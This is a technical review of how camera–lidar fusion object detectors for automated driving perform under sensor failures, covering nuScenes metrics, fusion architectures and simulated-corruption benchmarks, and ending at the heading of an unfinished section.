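# Robustness of camera–lidar fusion detectors to sensor failure and missing sensors

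## How does a vehicle combine cameras and lidar, and what can go wrong with them?

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that combines camera images with lidar's laser distance measurements to find the objects around a vehicle. Many automated cars depend on one to locate other cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and the car's path-planning software uses the results. A fusion detector usually detects objects more accurately than a network that uses only one of the sensors. But either sensor can break, slip out of position or deliver data late, and researchers have mostly trained and tested fusion detectors on recordings in which both sensors worked.

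Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation system (Waymo, 2024). After more than 200 million driverless miles, the company still wants all three types of sensor and says that cameras "aren't enough" (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Waymo is not a neutral judge, since it has already invested in lidar, but detection benchmarks support the same conclusion.

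### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour and brightness at each pixel. A pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same patch of the image. A network that uses only images has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size, and it often puts objects in the wrong place. Images do, however, provide plenty of the detail needed to distinguish a cyclist from a signpost.

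A lidar measures distance directly. It sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the relation as

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\tau$$

where R is the distance, c the speed of light and τ the time of the round trip. An echo from a car 50 m away comes back after a third of a microsecond. By steering its beams across the surroundings the lidar builds up a point cloud, the set of 3D points that it measures in one sweep.

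Lidar points are accurate to a few centimetres, but they are sparse, and the echo weakens quickly with distance. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (Li and Ibanez-Guzman, 2020) uses a power equation in which the received power rises with the reflectance of the surface and the share of light that passes through the air, and falls with the square of the distance. A car at 100 m therefore returns roughly a hundredth of the power that it would return at 10 m, and even less if it is black or in fog.

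The detector has to produce 3D boxes from these data. Seven numbers define each box: three for its centre, three for its width, length and height, and one for its yaw, the heading angle seen from above. The detector also gives each box a class such as "car", a confidence score and often a speed.

### How researchers score the boxes

Much of the evidence on fusion detectors comes from one dataset, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues presented in *nuScenes* (2019). They drove two cars through Boston and Singapore and selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Each car had six cameras that together covered the full circle, one spinning lidar with 32 beams, and five radars, which camera–lidar detectors don't use. Each camera took 12 images a second and the lidar rotated 20 times a second, but annotators drew boxes around objects at only two moments in each second of recording, about 40,000 in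 total.

The benchmark's annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A detector therefore gets no credit for finding an object that appears only in the images, which biases the benchmark somewhat towards lidar.

The standard score is mean average precision, or mAP. A predicted box counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object's centre on the ground plane. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) is the normalised area under the curve that results, leaving out the parts where either value is below 10%. The nuScenes benchmark computes it for ten classes and for matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, then averages the forty values:

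$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{10 \cdot 4}\sum_{c}\sum_{d \in \{0.5,\,1,\,2,\,4\}} \mathrm{AP}_{c,d}$$

Older benchmarks required the predicted box to overlap the real one. Caesar and colleagues dropped that rule because a pedestrian or bicycle covers so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap, and camera-only detectors often make such errors.

The nuScenes Detection Score, NDS, also takes account of how good the matching boxes are. It uses five average errors over all matches within 2 m: position in metres, size as one minus the overlap after alignment, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and the share of wrong attributes (such as "sitting" for a standing pedestrian). With these errors as $e_1$ to $e_5$,

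$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[\,5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,\,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an mAP of 0.720 for its detector, CMT, with five errors of 0.279, 0.235, 0.308, 0.259 and 0.112. Subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.807. Adding five times the mAP, which is 3.600, and dividing the total by 10 gives an NDS of 0.741. Papers usually multiply both mAP and NDS by 100.

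Half of NDS thus depends only on objects the detector found, so NDS falls slowly when a detector starts to miss objects. This makes mAP the better measure of the effect of losing a sensor. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues (2022) cut a lidar's view to 120 degrees and found that CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, kept 66% of its NDS but 27% of its mAP.

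The same scores give a check on how far the two sensors complement each other. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar-only detector, PointPillars, with a camera-only one, MonoDIS. Their mAP was almost identical, 30.5 and 30.4, but they earned it on different objects:

| Class | PointPillars, lidar only (AP, %) | MonoDIS, camera only (AP, %) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
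| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |

A bicycle is thin and returns few lidar echoes, and a cone is easy to spot in an image but easy to miss in a point cloud. Some of the camera detector's lead on rare classes came from training that showed it those classes more often. The camera detector was less accurate than lidar at placing boxes (an average error of 74 cm versus 52 cm) and estimating speed (1.55 m/s versus 0.32 m/s).

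Lidar-only detectors have since moved well ahead of camera-only ones. The camera-only, lidar-only and combined versions of CMT score 42.9, 65.3 and 72.0 mAP on the nuScenes test set. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) lists test scores for a range of detectors, and they fall in the same order, with 35.8 to 42.2 for cameras, 52.8 to 65.5 for lidar and 66.8 to 72.5 for both. Its camera-only entries date from 2021 and 2022, so the list probably overstates the present gap.

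Cameras help most at a distance, where lidar points are sparser. When Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) added images to their lidar detector in *TransFusion*, its mAP rose by 5.1 points on objects within 15 m and by 8.4 points on those beyond 30 m. On the Waymo Open Dataset, adding images raised a version of mAP weighted by heading accuracy by only 0.6 points. Bai and colleagues suspect that images help less there because the point clouds are denser and the object classes are coarser.

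### From raw data to boxes

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes one fairly simple example of how a detector combines cameras and lidar. Liang and colleagues published a different detector under the same name that year, so the labels BEVFusion-MIT (Liu's) and BEVFusion-PKU (Liang's) distinguish them.

BEVFusion-MIT begins with two separate encoder networks. One turns each of the six 256 × 704-pixel camera images into a 32 × 88 grid of features, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a patch of the image. The other sorts the lidar points into 3D cells 7.5 cm wide and computes features for those cells.

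The camera and lidar features do not yet share a coordinate system. Lidar features already have a position in 3D, so the network flattens them along the height axis into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down grid around the vehicle. Camera features have no depth yet, so for each one the network predicts a probability for each of 118 depths between 1 and 60 m, then places a copy of the feature at each depth, scaled by that depth's probability. Six cameras yield about two million copies per frame.

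Calibration determines where the copies land. In the notation of Yan and colleagues, an image position (u, v) at depth d corresponds to the 3D point

$$p = T\,K^{-1}\,(u d,\; v d,\; d,\; 1)^{\top}$$

K, the camera's intrinsic matrix, describes how its lens maps directions to pixels. T, the extrinsic calibration, is the rotation and translation between the camera's coordinates and the lidar's. The network then adds up the camera features that fall into each BEV cell, which is typically 0.4 m wide. Since the geometry changes only if the calibration does, Liu and colleagues save time by computing each copy's cell once, in advance. If a camera later turns on its mount by one degree, a feature 40 m away lands about 70 cm to the side, nearly two cells off, and no step in the computation checks for this error.

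The network stacks the camera and lidar BEV grids and passes them through convolutional layers, which can compensate for small offsets between the grids. Liu and colleagues included these layers because inexact depth predictions can cause such offsets. A detection head then produces a heatmap for each class, with peaks at likely object centres, and also predicts each object's size, heading and speed.

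BEVFusion-MIT uses deep fusion, which merges features that separate encoders have already extracted from each sensor's data. Early fusion combines the sensors closer to the raw data. The detector projects each lidar point into an image, attaches the image information at that location to the point, and then processes the enriched point cloud as a lidar detector would. This discards most of the camera information, because Liu and colleagues calculate that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of camera features have a matching lidar point. Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and merges their boxes afterwards, so if one sensor fails, the other's detector still works normally. Yu and colleagues note that late fusion is hard to train as a single system, since the merging step is usually not differentiable, and that it leaves engineers with more separate modules to maintain.

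Deep fusion detectors also differ in where they combine data from the two sensors. BEVFusion-MIT merges whole grids, cell by cell, whether or not a cell contains an object. Other designs use object queries, which are learned vectors that a transformer (a network built on attention, the selective weighting of inputs) turns into one candidate box each. TransFusion, the detector of Bai and colleagues, proposes candidates mainly from lidar. It computes a heatmap from lidar features, with some input from the images, and turns the highest peaks into queries. A first layer turns each query into a provisional box using lidar data alone. Calibration then gives the box's position in the image, and a second layer adds image features from around that position, giving less weight to those farther away. In CMT, queries start from reference points spread through 3D space, and each attends to image and lidar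 features at the same time. This difference matters when the lidar stops, because a detector that gets its candidates from lidar then has no boxes to refine with image features.

### Four groups of failure

An impact or electrical fault can stop a camera or lidar from producing any data. Guo points out that bearings can also wear out in most commercial lidars, which steer their beams with moving mirrors or prisms.

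Partial loss takes more forms than total loss. Cameras are small and sit low on the car, where mud reaches the lens. An obstruction can block part of a lidar's field of view, and fog or snow scatters its pulses. A lidar can also miss single objects. Yu and colleagues show a recording from a rainy day in which a white car has a normal set of lidar points and the black car beside it has almost none, as the power equation predicts for a surface that reflects too little light. Bad weather often degrades both sensors at once.

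In spatial misalignment, the data are intact but the calibration no longer matches the sensors' true positions. Vibration and loose mountings cause this misalignment, and Yu and colleagues note that the errors can accumulate with mileage.

Temporal misalignment means that the detector fuses camera and lidar data from different moments as if they were simultaneous. To avoid this, nuScenes triggered each camera as the lidar beam swept past the middle of that camera's view. On an ordinary vehicle, an unstable computer, a loose connector or a cable with too little bandwidth can delay one stream, in rare cases by more than a minute. A delay of a tenth of a second shifts a car crossing at 15 m/s by 1.5 m between the two streams.

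All of these are sensor failures, meaning that nobody chose them to cause harm. In an attack, someone changes the sensor input to make the detector err. An attacker therefore looks for the worst case rather than the ordinary cases that accidents produce.

### Two requirements for a fusion detector

According to Yu and colleagues, an ideal fusion detector should clearly outperform any single-sensor detector when both sensors work, and if one sensor is lost, it should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining one.

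CMT is more accurate with both sensors, scoring 72.0 mAP against 65.3 for its lidar-only version. Keeping a fusion detector working when a sensor fails has proved harder. Yu and colleagues removed all lidar points from the input of three fusion detectors, including TransFusion, and all three scored zero, although the images were untouched and a camera-only detector, DETR3D, reached 34.9 mAP on the same scenes. They conclude that fusion detectors that fail in this way should be replaced by late fusion, which uses two separate networks and a merging step. Four years later, *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) still reports that detectors that merge both sensors in a shared BEV grid deteriorate substantially when one sensor's data are missing or corrupted.

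The second requirement sets only a minimum, and a low one for the loss of lidar. Judged by the three versions of CMT, a combined detector that just met the requirement would fall from 72.0 to 42.9 mAP on losing its lidar, a retention ratio (score under failure divided by score on clean data) of 0.60. On losing its cameras, its ratio would be 0.91. The minimum also depends on which detector is used for comparison. On the nuScenes validation set, DETR3D scores 34.9 mAP and the camera-only CMT 40.6, so a fusion detector that scores 38 without lidar would meet the requirement only if it were compared with DETR3D.

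## How are sensor failures simulated and scored?

Public driving datasets contain few recordings of broken or misaligned sensors, so researchers simulate failures by deleting or distorting some of the data recorded by working sensors. They then run an already trained detector on the altered data. The annotated boxes stay the same because the objects in the scene haven't changed, so researchers can compare the detector's results with and without the failure on identical scenes. They also choose which failures to include, how severe to make them and how to combine the scores, and these choices can change which detector looks more robust.

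### Building a damaged dataset

Yu and colleagues applied seven kinds of failure to nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and named the results nuScenes-R and Waymo-R. Three affect the lidar: a restricted field of view, missing points on individual objects, and frozen frames, where the detector receives the previous sweep again. The other four affect the cameras: missing images, mud on the lens, frozen frames, and wrong extrinsic calibration.

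To simulate a dirty camera lens, Yu and colleagues sprayed real mud on transparent film, held the film over a lens, photographed a white background, cut out the spots and pasted them onto the dataset's images. They also tested frozen frames at nine levels, from 10% to 90% of all frames. Scores fell roughly linearly as the percentage rose, whether the frozen frames were scattered or consecutive, so the final benchmark uses only the 50% level.

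Yu and colleagues describe the object failure less clearly. In one place they describe deleting the points inside a box with probability 0.5, and in another, deleting all of an object's points with probability 0.5. The second reading fits the results better, because the mAP of the lidar-only detector CenterPoint falls by exactly half, from 56.8 to 28.4.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines a wider set of 27 corruptions, the field's word for any damage to input data. Four imitate weather, ten imitate sensor faults such as noise or interference between lidars, three come from motion, eight change single objects, and two misalign the sensors. Each has five severities, which makes 135 test conditions. Applying them to three datasets produced nuScenes-C, Waymo-C and KITTI-C, although KITTI-C has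 only 24 of the corruptions because the older KITTI dataset lacks some of the necessary data. Only six of the 24 trained detectors tested were fusion detectors.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors on nuScenes with ten types of corruption at three severities. Yu and colleagues' toolkit corrupts data as the detector loads them. Beemelmanns and colleagues considered this awkward to use with other software, so MultiCorrupt saves a complete corrupted dataset instead.

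*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept many of MultiCorrupt's settings and added combined failures. Six of its 16 corruptions pair a camera fault (lost cameras or lost frames) with a lidar fault (fewer beams, interference or missing echoes).

| Failure | nuScenes-R | MultiCorrupt | MSC-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar field of view | 180°, 120° or nothing left | – | – |
| Lidar beams (of 32) | – | 16, 8 or 4 left | 8, 16 or 20 removed |
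| Lidar points | objects' points deleted with probability 0.5 | 70, 80 or 90% deleted | 75, 85 or 95% drop ratio for echoes |
| Missing images | one camera, or all but the front | each image with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 2, 4 or 5 cameras; or frames with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6 |
| Dirty lens | photographed mud | – | – |
| Calibration error | rotation of 0–5° and a small shift, separately for each camera | 1°, 2° or 3°, with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | same as MultiCorrupt |
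| Frozen frames | 50% | probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | same as MultiCorrupt |
| Fog (visibility) | – | 300, 150 or 50 m | same as MultiCorrupt |
| Snowfall | – | 5, 35 or 70 mm/h | same as MultiCorrupt |

MultiCorrupt also darkens and overexposes images, and both it and MSC-Bench add random jitter to imitate vibration.

In these tests, only Yu and colleagues remove every lidar point. The "LiDAR failure" test in RoboBEV, the benchmark from Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, keeps the points in a 90-degree view to the front because none of their fusion detectors could work without any lidar points. The scores would therefore overstate the detectors' robustness if read as results for complete lidar loss.

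The name nuScenes-C is also ambiguous. RoboBEV uses it for its main dataset, which has eight camera corruptions at three severities. The lidar-only benchmark Robo3D uses it for a third dataset, which has eight lidar corruptions. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses Robo3D's version. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes nuScenes-C as having 20 corruptions in four categories, which matches none of the three.

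Recent papers also select and combine corruptions from existing benchmarks. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only rain, fog and sunlight from KITTI-C. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) takes lidar corruptions from Robo3D and camera corruptions from RoboBEV, then adds snow, fog and motion blur that affect both sensors at equal severity. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) uses other papers' scores only as context, because the corruptions, severities, trained networks and scoring code all differ, and bases its claims on baselines it reran. That seems the right approach for anyone comparing these scores.

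### Two ways to express the damage

Most benchmarks report a retention ratio. Let M be the score, either mAP or NDS, and let c be a corruption with S severities. Then

$$R_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

and the overall ratio R is the mean of R_c over all corruptions. Yu and colleagues call this R, Beemelmanns and colleagues call it Resistance Ability, MSC-Bench has a Resilience Score and RoboBEV a resilience rate. Dong and colleagues report the relative corruption error, which is simply 1 − R.

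The alternative is to compare a detector with a baseline detector under the same corruption:

$$\mathrm{RRA}_c = \frac{\sum_{s} M_{c,s}}{\sum_{s} M^{\text{base}}_{c,s}} - 1$$

Relative Resistance Ability (RRA) compares a detector's score under corruption with that of a baseline, which in MultiCorrupt is BEVFusion-MIT. For example, when the lidar loses beams, CMT's NDS falls from 72.9 to 57.3 (78.6% of its clean score), while BEVFusion-MIT's falls from 71.4 to 48.3 (67.6%). CMT's RRA is therefore 57.3 / 48.3 − 1, or about +19%.

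The retention ratio and RRA can rank detectors differently. In snow, the detector SparseFusion keeps 77.0% of its clean NDS, slightly less than BEVFusion-MIT's 77.4%. But because SparseFusion starts from a higher clean score, its NDS in snow is still higher, with an RRA of +1.9%.

RoboBEV has a baseline measure of its own, the corruption error. It divides a detector's shortfall from a perfect NDS by the shortfall of the camera-only detector DETR3D:

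$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s (1-\mathrm{NDS}_{c,s})}{\sum_s (1-\mathrm{NDS}^{\text{base}}_{c,s})}$$

Here a value below 100% means that the detector does better than DETR3D.

### How the scores can mislead

NDS falls more slowly than mAP when a detector misses objects. With only 120 degrees of lidar, TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 20.3 and its NDS from 70.9 to 45.8. The retention ratio for the same boxes on the same scenes is 0.30 by mAP and 0.65 by NDS.

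Splitting NDS into its two equally weighted halves, mAP and box accuracy, locates the loss:

| TransFusion's NDS | From mAP | From box accuracy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | 33.5 | 37.4 | 70.9 |
| 120° of lidar | 10.2 | 35.6 | 45.8 |

The mAP part lost 23.3 points and the accuracy part lost 1.8. The detector still places its boxes well inside the remaining third of the circle. It misses most objects outside that third, but the accuracy part only counts errors in boxes that match an object, so missed objects don't lower it.

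The effect is even stronger in RoboBEV's 90-degree test. TransFusion's mAP drops from 0.645 to 0.034, so it finds almost nothing, but its NDS drops only from 0.689 to 0.347. About 0.330 of the remaining NDS comes from box accuracy. MultiCorrupt, RoboBEV and MSC-Bench all compute their main robustness scores for detection from NDS, so a ratio of 0.8 in one of them may hide a considerably larger loss of objects.

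A ratio also favors a detector that is weak on clean data, because it has less accuracy to lose. On nuScenes-R, PointAugmenting has an R of 0.72 and MVX-Net only 0.63. But MVX-Net has the higher mAP both on clean data (61.0 against 46.9) and on average under failure (38.4 against 33.7), so on these figures it is the better choice for a car.

RoboBEV gives a clearer example, although both detectors use only cameras. DETR3D scores 0.422 NDS on clean data and keeps 71% of that under corruption, while Sparse4D scores 0.544 and keeps 55%. Both therefore end up at 0.299. Their corruption errors, 100.00% and 100.01%, correctly reflect this tie, but the retention ratio penalises Sparse4D for its higher clean score. Ratios are still useful for finding which failure hurts a given detector most, but the absolute score under failure is safer for comparing detectors.

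Averaging over corruptions also hides large differences between them. TransFusion's overall R of 0.79 on nuScenes-R combines 0.98 for camera failures with 0.40 for lidar failures. The published averages for the three fusion detectors match the mean of only six of the seven cases, with object failure left out. Including it lowers TransFusion's average to 0.75. The average uses the field-of-view case at 120 degrees, so it excludes complete lidar loss, on which TransFusion scores zero. Four of the six included cases are camera failures.

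The mix of corruptions can reverse a ranking. DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-MIT appear in both MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench, with identical clean scores. DeepInteraction is on average 7.2% worse than the baseline, BEVFusion-MIT, in MultiCorrupt but 6.9% better in MSC-Bench. Both results are valid because a robustness ranking depends on which failures are included and how much weight each gets.

Averaging over severity levels can also hide a threshold. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that detector performance was stable at the first two levels of fog and temporal misalignment but dropped sharply at the third. In the misalignment tests of MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench, higher severity means that calibration errors are both larger and more frequent. At the mildest level, the calibration is rotated by one degree in about one-fifth of the data.

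None of these summary scores directly tests Yu and colleagues' requirement that a fusion detector with a failed sensor should perform at least as well as a detector built for the remaining sensor. The RRA formula could easily test this if the single-sensor detector were used as the baseline.

### How closely simulated failures match real ones

A detector's measured robustness to snow can depend heavily on how the snow is simulated. TransFusion keeps 95% of its mAP in Dong and colleagues' simulated snow but 75% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt's, even though NDS usually falls less than mAP. Both benchmarks corrupt the same dataset and base their lidar snow on the same published simulator, so much of the difference probably comes from the severity settings and how they treat the images.

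Scores also depend on the original dataset, so a statement like "this detector loses half its accuracy in snow" means little without the dataset's name. The lidar-only detector PointPillars keeps 47% of its score in snow on KITTI-C and more than 99% on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suspect that nuScenes detectors tolerate bad weather because their training data include some, such as rain. KITTI's stricter rule for matching boxes may also contribute to the difference.

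Some simulations have a better physical basis than others. Fog weakens lidar echoes and scatters light back from the droplets, creating false points. Dong and colleagues use simulators that model such effects, as do Beemelmanns and colleagues, and MultiCorrupt matches the fog in the images to the fog in the point cloud. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, imitate fog and heavy rain by deleting lidar points at random, with the same probability at every distance. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also deletes points at random to represent reduced visibility. Random deletion is a fair test of how detectors handle sparse data, but it imitates fog poorly because real fog would remove the weak echoes of distant objects first. Kumar and colleagues checked realism by looking at samples, a method that can catch an absurd image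 but provides little evidence of its effect on a detector.

Several groups have compared simulations with real recordings, mostly for weather and darkness. Dong and colleagues report that detectors perform consistently in simulated and real bad weather. Xie and colleagues found that pixel values in simulated camera images have a similar distribution to those in real ones. This is weak evidence, since they also found that motion blur barely changes the distribution but does a lot of harm to detection. As a stronger check, they trained a camera-only detector, FCOS3D, on daytime images and tested it on real night scenes, where it scored 0.085 NDS. Adding simulated corruptions to the training images raised this to 0.125, so the simulations share something with real darkness. But the same detector scores 0.388 by day, so most of the gap remains.

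The most direct comparison comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took many networks for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling each pixel of an image, and tested them on 15 simulated corruptions and on real driving images from fog, snow, rain and night. They then asked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other. The correlation was 0.76 overall, but it varied widely by type:

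| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow did best, although it looks different from real snow to people, which is another reason to distrust visual checks. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulations are reliable for comparing networks on average. But a correlation doesn't show whether the simulated performance loss is the right size, and the study didn't include lidar or 3D boxes.

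*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained a lidar-only detector on different mixtures of clear-weather, simulated-snow and real-snow data. Adding some real-snow data to the clear-weather data greatly improved detection of cars, pedestrians and trucks in snow. The simulated data helped cover more scenes and distances, while the real recordings captured how the sensor actually responds to snow.

Detectors can also be tested without simulation, on bad-weather recordings. The DENSE dataset, for instance, has about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, plus 1,500 from a fog chamber. But Dong and colleagues point out that such datasets tend to be small and come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data. If a detector does badly on them, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the fog or the unfamiliar city.

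Real recordings also show that failures are rarely as clear-cut as in the benchmarks. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted K-Radar, a dataset with 58 driving sequences in varied weather, by the state of the camera image. The image was clear in 21 sequences and entirely blocked by snow, rain or fog in 9. In the other 28, some images were partly blocked and partly usable. When the camera was entirely blocked, the lidar's view could be degraded too. Yu and colleagues' benchmark simulates only one failure at a time, which probably makes fusion look better than it is. MSC-Bench found that lost cameras and missing lidar echoes each did little harm alone but substantial harm together. In KITTI-C's snow, which affects both sensors, the fusion detector Focals Conv falls from 85.9 to 34.8 average precision on cars, while the lidar-only detector SECOND falls from 81.6 to 52.3.

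How often each failure happens is the largest gap. Yu and colleagues say that their cases are rare on the road, and then apply them to every scene to make the test extreme. Dong and colleagues also damage all the data. That is sensible for measuring a detector's reaction to a failure, but it can't give the average performance of a car in service, which would be

$$\bar{M} = \sum_c p_c\,M_c$$

where p_c is the share of driving time spent in condition c, with healthy sensors as one of the conditions. A plain average over corruptions sets every p_c to the same value and leaves healthy driving out. It thus treats a 70 mm/h snowstorm as exactly as common as a camera fault. Xie and colleagues even set their severities so as not to destroy performance completely, which keeps the test informative but ties severity to what detectors can survive rather than to what happens on roads.

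In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) released the newest tool, a set of 94 routines that damage camera, lidar and radar data at four severities. The routines label each frame with the type and severity of its fault, and they can produce bursts, or unbroken runs of bad frames. MultiCorrupt chooses bad frames independently, but a loose cable is more likely to cause a burst. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets of difficult driving mostly cover weather and include few hardware, calibration or software faults. For those faults, researchers have little real data to check simulations against and no shared estimate of how often they occur.

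## Why does losing lidar hurt more than losing cameras?

Yu and colleagues tested three fusion detectors, PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion, and all three scored zero without lidar points on both nuScenes and Waymo. Losing cameras did far less harm to TransFusion, the strongest of the three, which scored 66.9 mAP on nuScenes with all six cameras and 64.4 with only the front one.

More recent detectors have the same weakness. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of them on nuScenes. The standard versions of the six detectors below were not trained to cope with a missing sensor. All values are mAP.

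| Detector | All data | No lidar | 120° of lidar | 4 of 32 lidar beams | Six black images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 | – | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 67.9 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 43.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 46.4 | 58.8 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.7 | 60.4 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 49.8 | 59.7 |

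Clean scores rise by four points from the top of the table to the bottom, but the scores without lidar stay at zero.

Losing cameras also lowers accuracy. *PoIFusion* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 65.1 mAP for TransFusion-L, the lidar-only version of TransFusion. Every detector in its comparison table scores lower than that when its images go black, so the simpler lidar-only network would have been the better choice for a car with no working cameras. MVX-Net fell especially far, from 61.0 to 17.5 mAP, when Yu and colleagues left it only the front camera. That is about half the 35.1 mAP that Liang and colleagues report for PointPillars, the lidar network it builds on, running alone. On Waymo data the same camera loss lowered MVX-Net's score by only 5.4 points, probably because images add less when point clouds are denser.

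Some of the difference between the sensors is unavoidable, because a good camera-only detector is much weaker than a good lidar-only one. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* gives single-sensor baselines for BEVFusion-MIT of 35.6 mAP for cameras and 64.7 for lidar. Set against the table, they split the damage in two:

| Sensor lost | Drop to the single-sensor baseline | Further drop in the fusion detector |
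| --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar | 32.9 (68.5 to 35.6) | 35.4 (35.6 to 0.2) |
| Cameras | 3.8 (68.5 to 64.7) | 5.9 (64.7 to 58.8) |

Slightly more than half of the damage from losing lidar therefore comes from the way the fusion detector works. Better design or training could in principle remove that part, but not the rest. Even *MambaFusion*, which was trained with sensors randomly removed, keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras but only 67.3% without lidar.

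### How a detector comes to depend on lidar

MVX-Net and PointAugmenting use early fusion, which attaches image features to lidar points. Without lidar points, no image information reaches the rest of the network, and training cannot change this.

TransFusion keeps all the image features available, but it needs lidar to find the relevant ones. Without points, the steps that Bai and colleagues describe go wrong one after another:

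1. The BEV grid of lidar features holds no trace of any object.
2. The heatmap peaks that become object queries no longer mark objects.
3. The first decoder layer predicts the centre of each provisional box as an offset from the query's position, so a query in the wrong place gives a box in the wrong place.
4. The second layer projects the misplaced box into an image and collects features from around it.

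In the last step, the network multiplies its attention to each image position (i, j) by a weight

$$M_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-c_x)^2+(j-c_y)^2}{\sigma r^2}\right)$$

where (c_x, c_y) is the projected centre of the box, r is the radius of a circle around its projected corners, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 1, the weight is 0.37 at a distance of r and about 0.0001 at 3r. A pedestrian in plain view of a camera therefore contributes almost nothing unless a provisional box already lies close by.

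Bai and colleagues knew that choosing queries from lidar alone could miss objects, so they added a step that lets images influence the heatmap. This step compresses each image into a row of column features and uses attention to spread them over the BEV grid. But each grid cell uses its own lidar feature to select image columns, so when the grid is empty, the cells have no object-specific information to guide the selection.

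Beemelmanns and colleagues say that TransFusion's queries rely solely on the point cloud. That is slightly overstated given this extra step, but their measurements fit the explanation. Among the five detectors they tested, TransFusion kept the smallest share of its NDS when the lidar lost beams (63.3%) and the largest when camera images went missing (98.5%).

BEVFusion-PKU is harder to explain. Liang and colleagues had identified the dependence on lidar in earlier detectors and designed theirs to avoid it. Its camera branch predicts depth from the images and fills its own BEV grid without any help from lidar. The two grids then merge:

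$$F_{\text{fused}} = f_{\text{adaptive}}\big(f_{\text{static}}([F_{\text{camera}},\,F_{\text{lidar}}])\big)$$

The brackets mean that the network stacks the two sets of features. A convolution with fixed weights, f_static, mixes them. Then f_adaptive scales each channel of the result by a factor between 0 and 1, which it computes from every channel's average over the whole grid. If the lidar features are all zero, the camera features still pass through, yet the detector scores 0.0 without lidar.

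The likely cause is how the combined detector was trained. Liang and colleagues first trained the camera and lidar branches separately, and the camera branch alone reached 22.7 mAP with the same detection head design. They then trained the combined detector for nine more epochs on data from both sensors, during which the convolution and the detection head could come to depend on strong lidar features wherever there was an object. An empty lidar grid gives these layers a combination of values that did not occur in training, including channel averages far from the usual ones.

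This account is an inference, but other results support it. CMT, which was trained with whole sensors randomly removed, keeps 38.3 mAP in the same test without lidar. CMT's architecture also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Liang and colleagues obtained their large advantage under lidar faults only after training on simulated faults. Their separate camera branch makes detection without lidar possible, but the rest of the network still has to learn to do it.

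SparseFusion also depends on lidar. It scores zero when the lidar data disappear, even though its camera and lidar branches detect objects almost independently before a light fusion step. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute its good results under partial damage to this separation, a plausible explanation when a sensor is noisy but not missing.

### Why TransFusion loses so little without cameras

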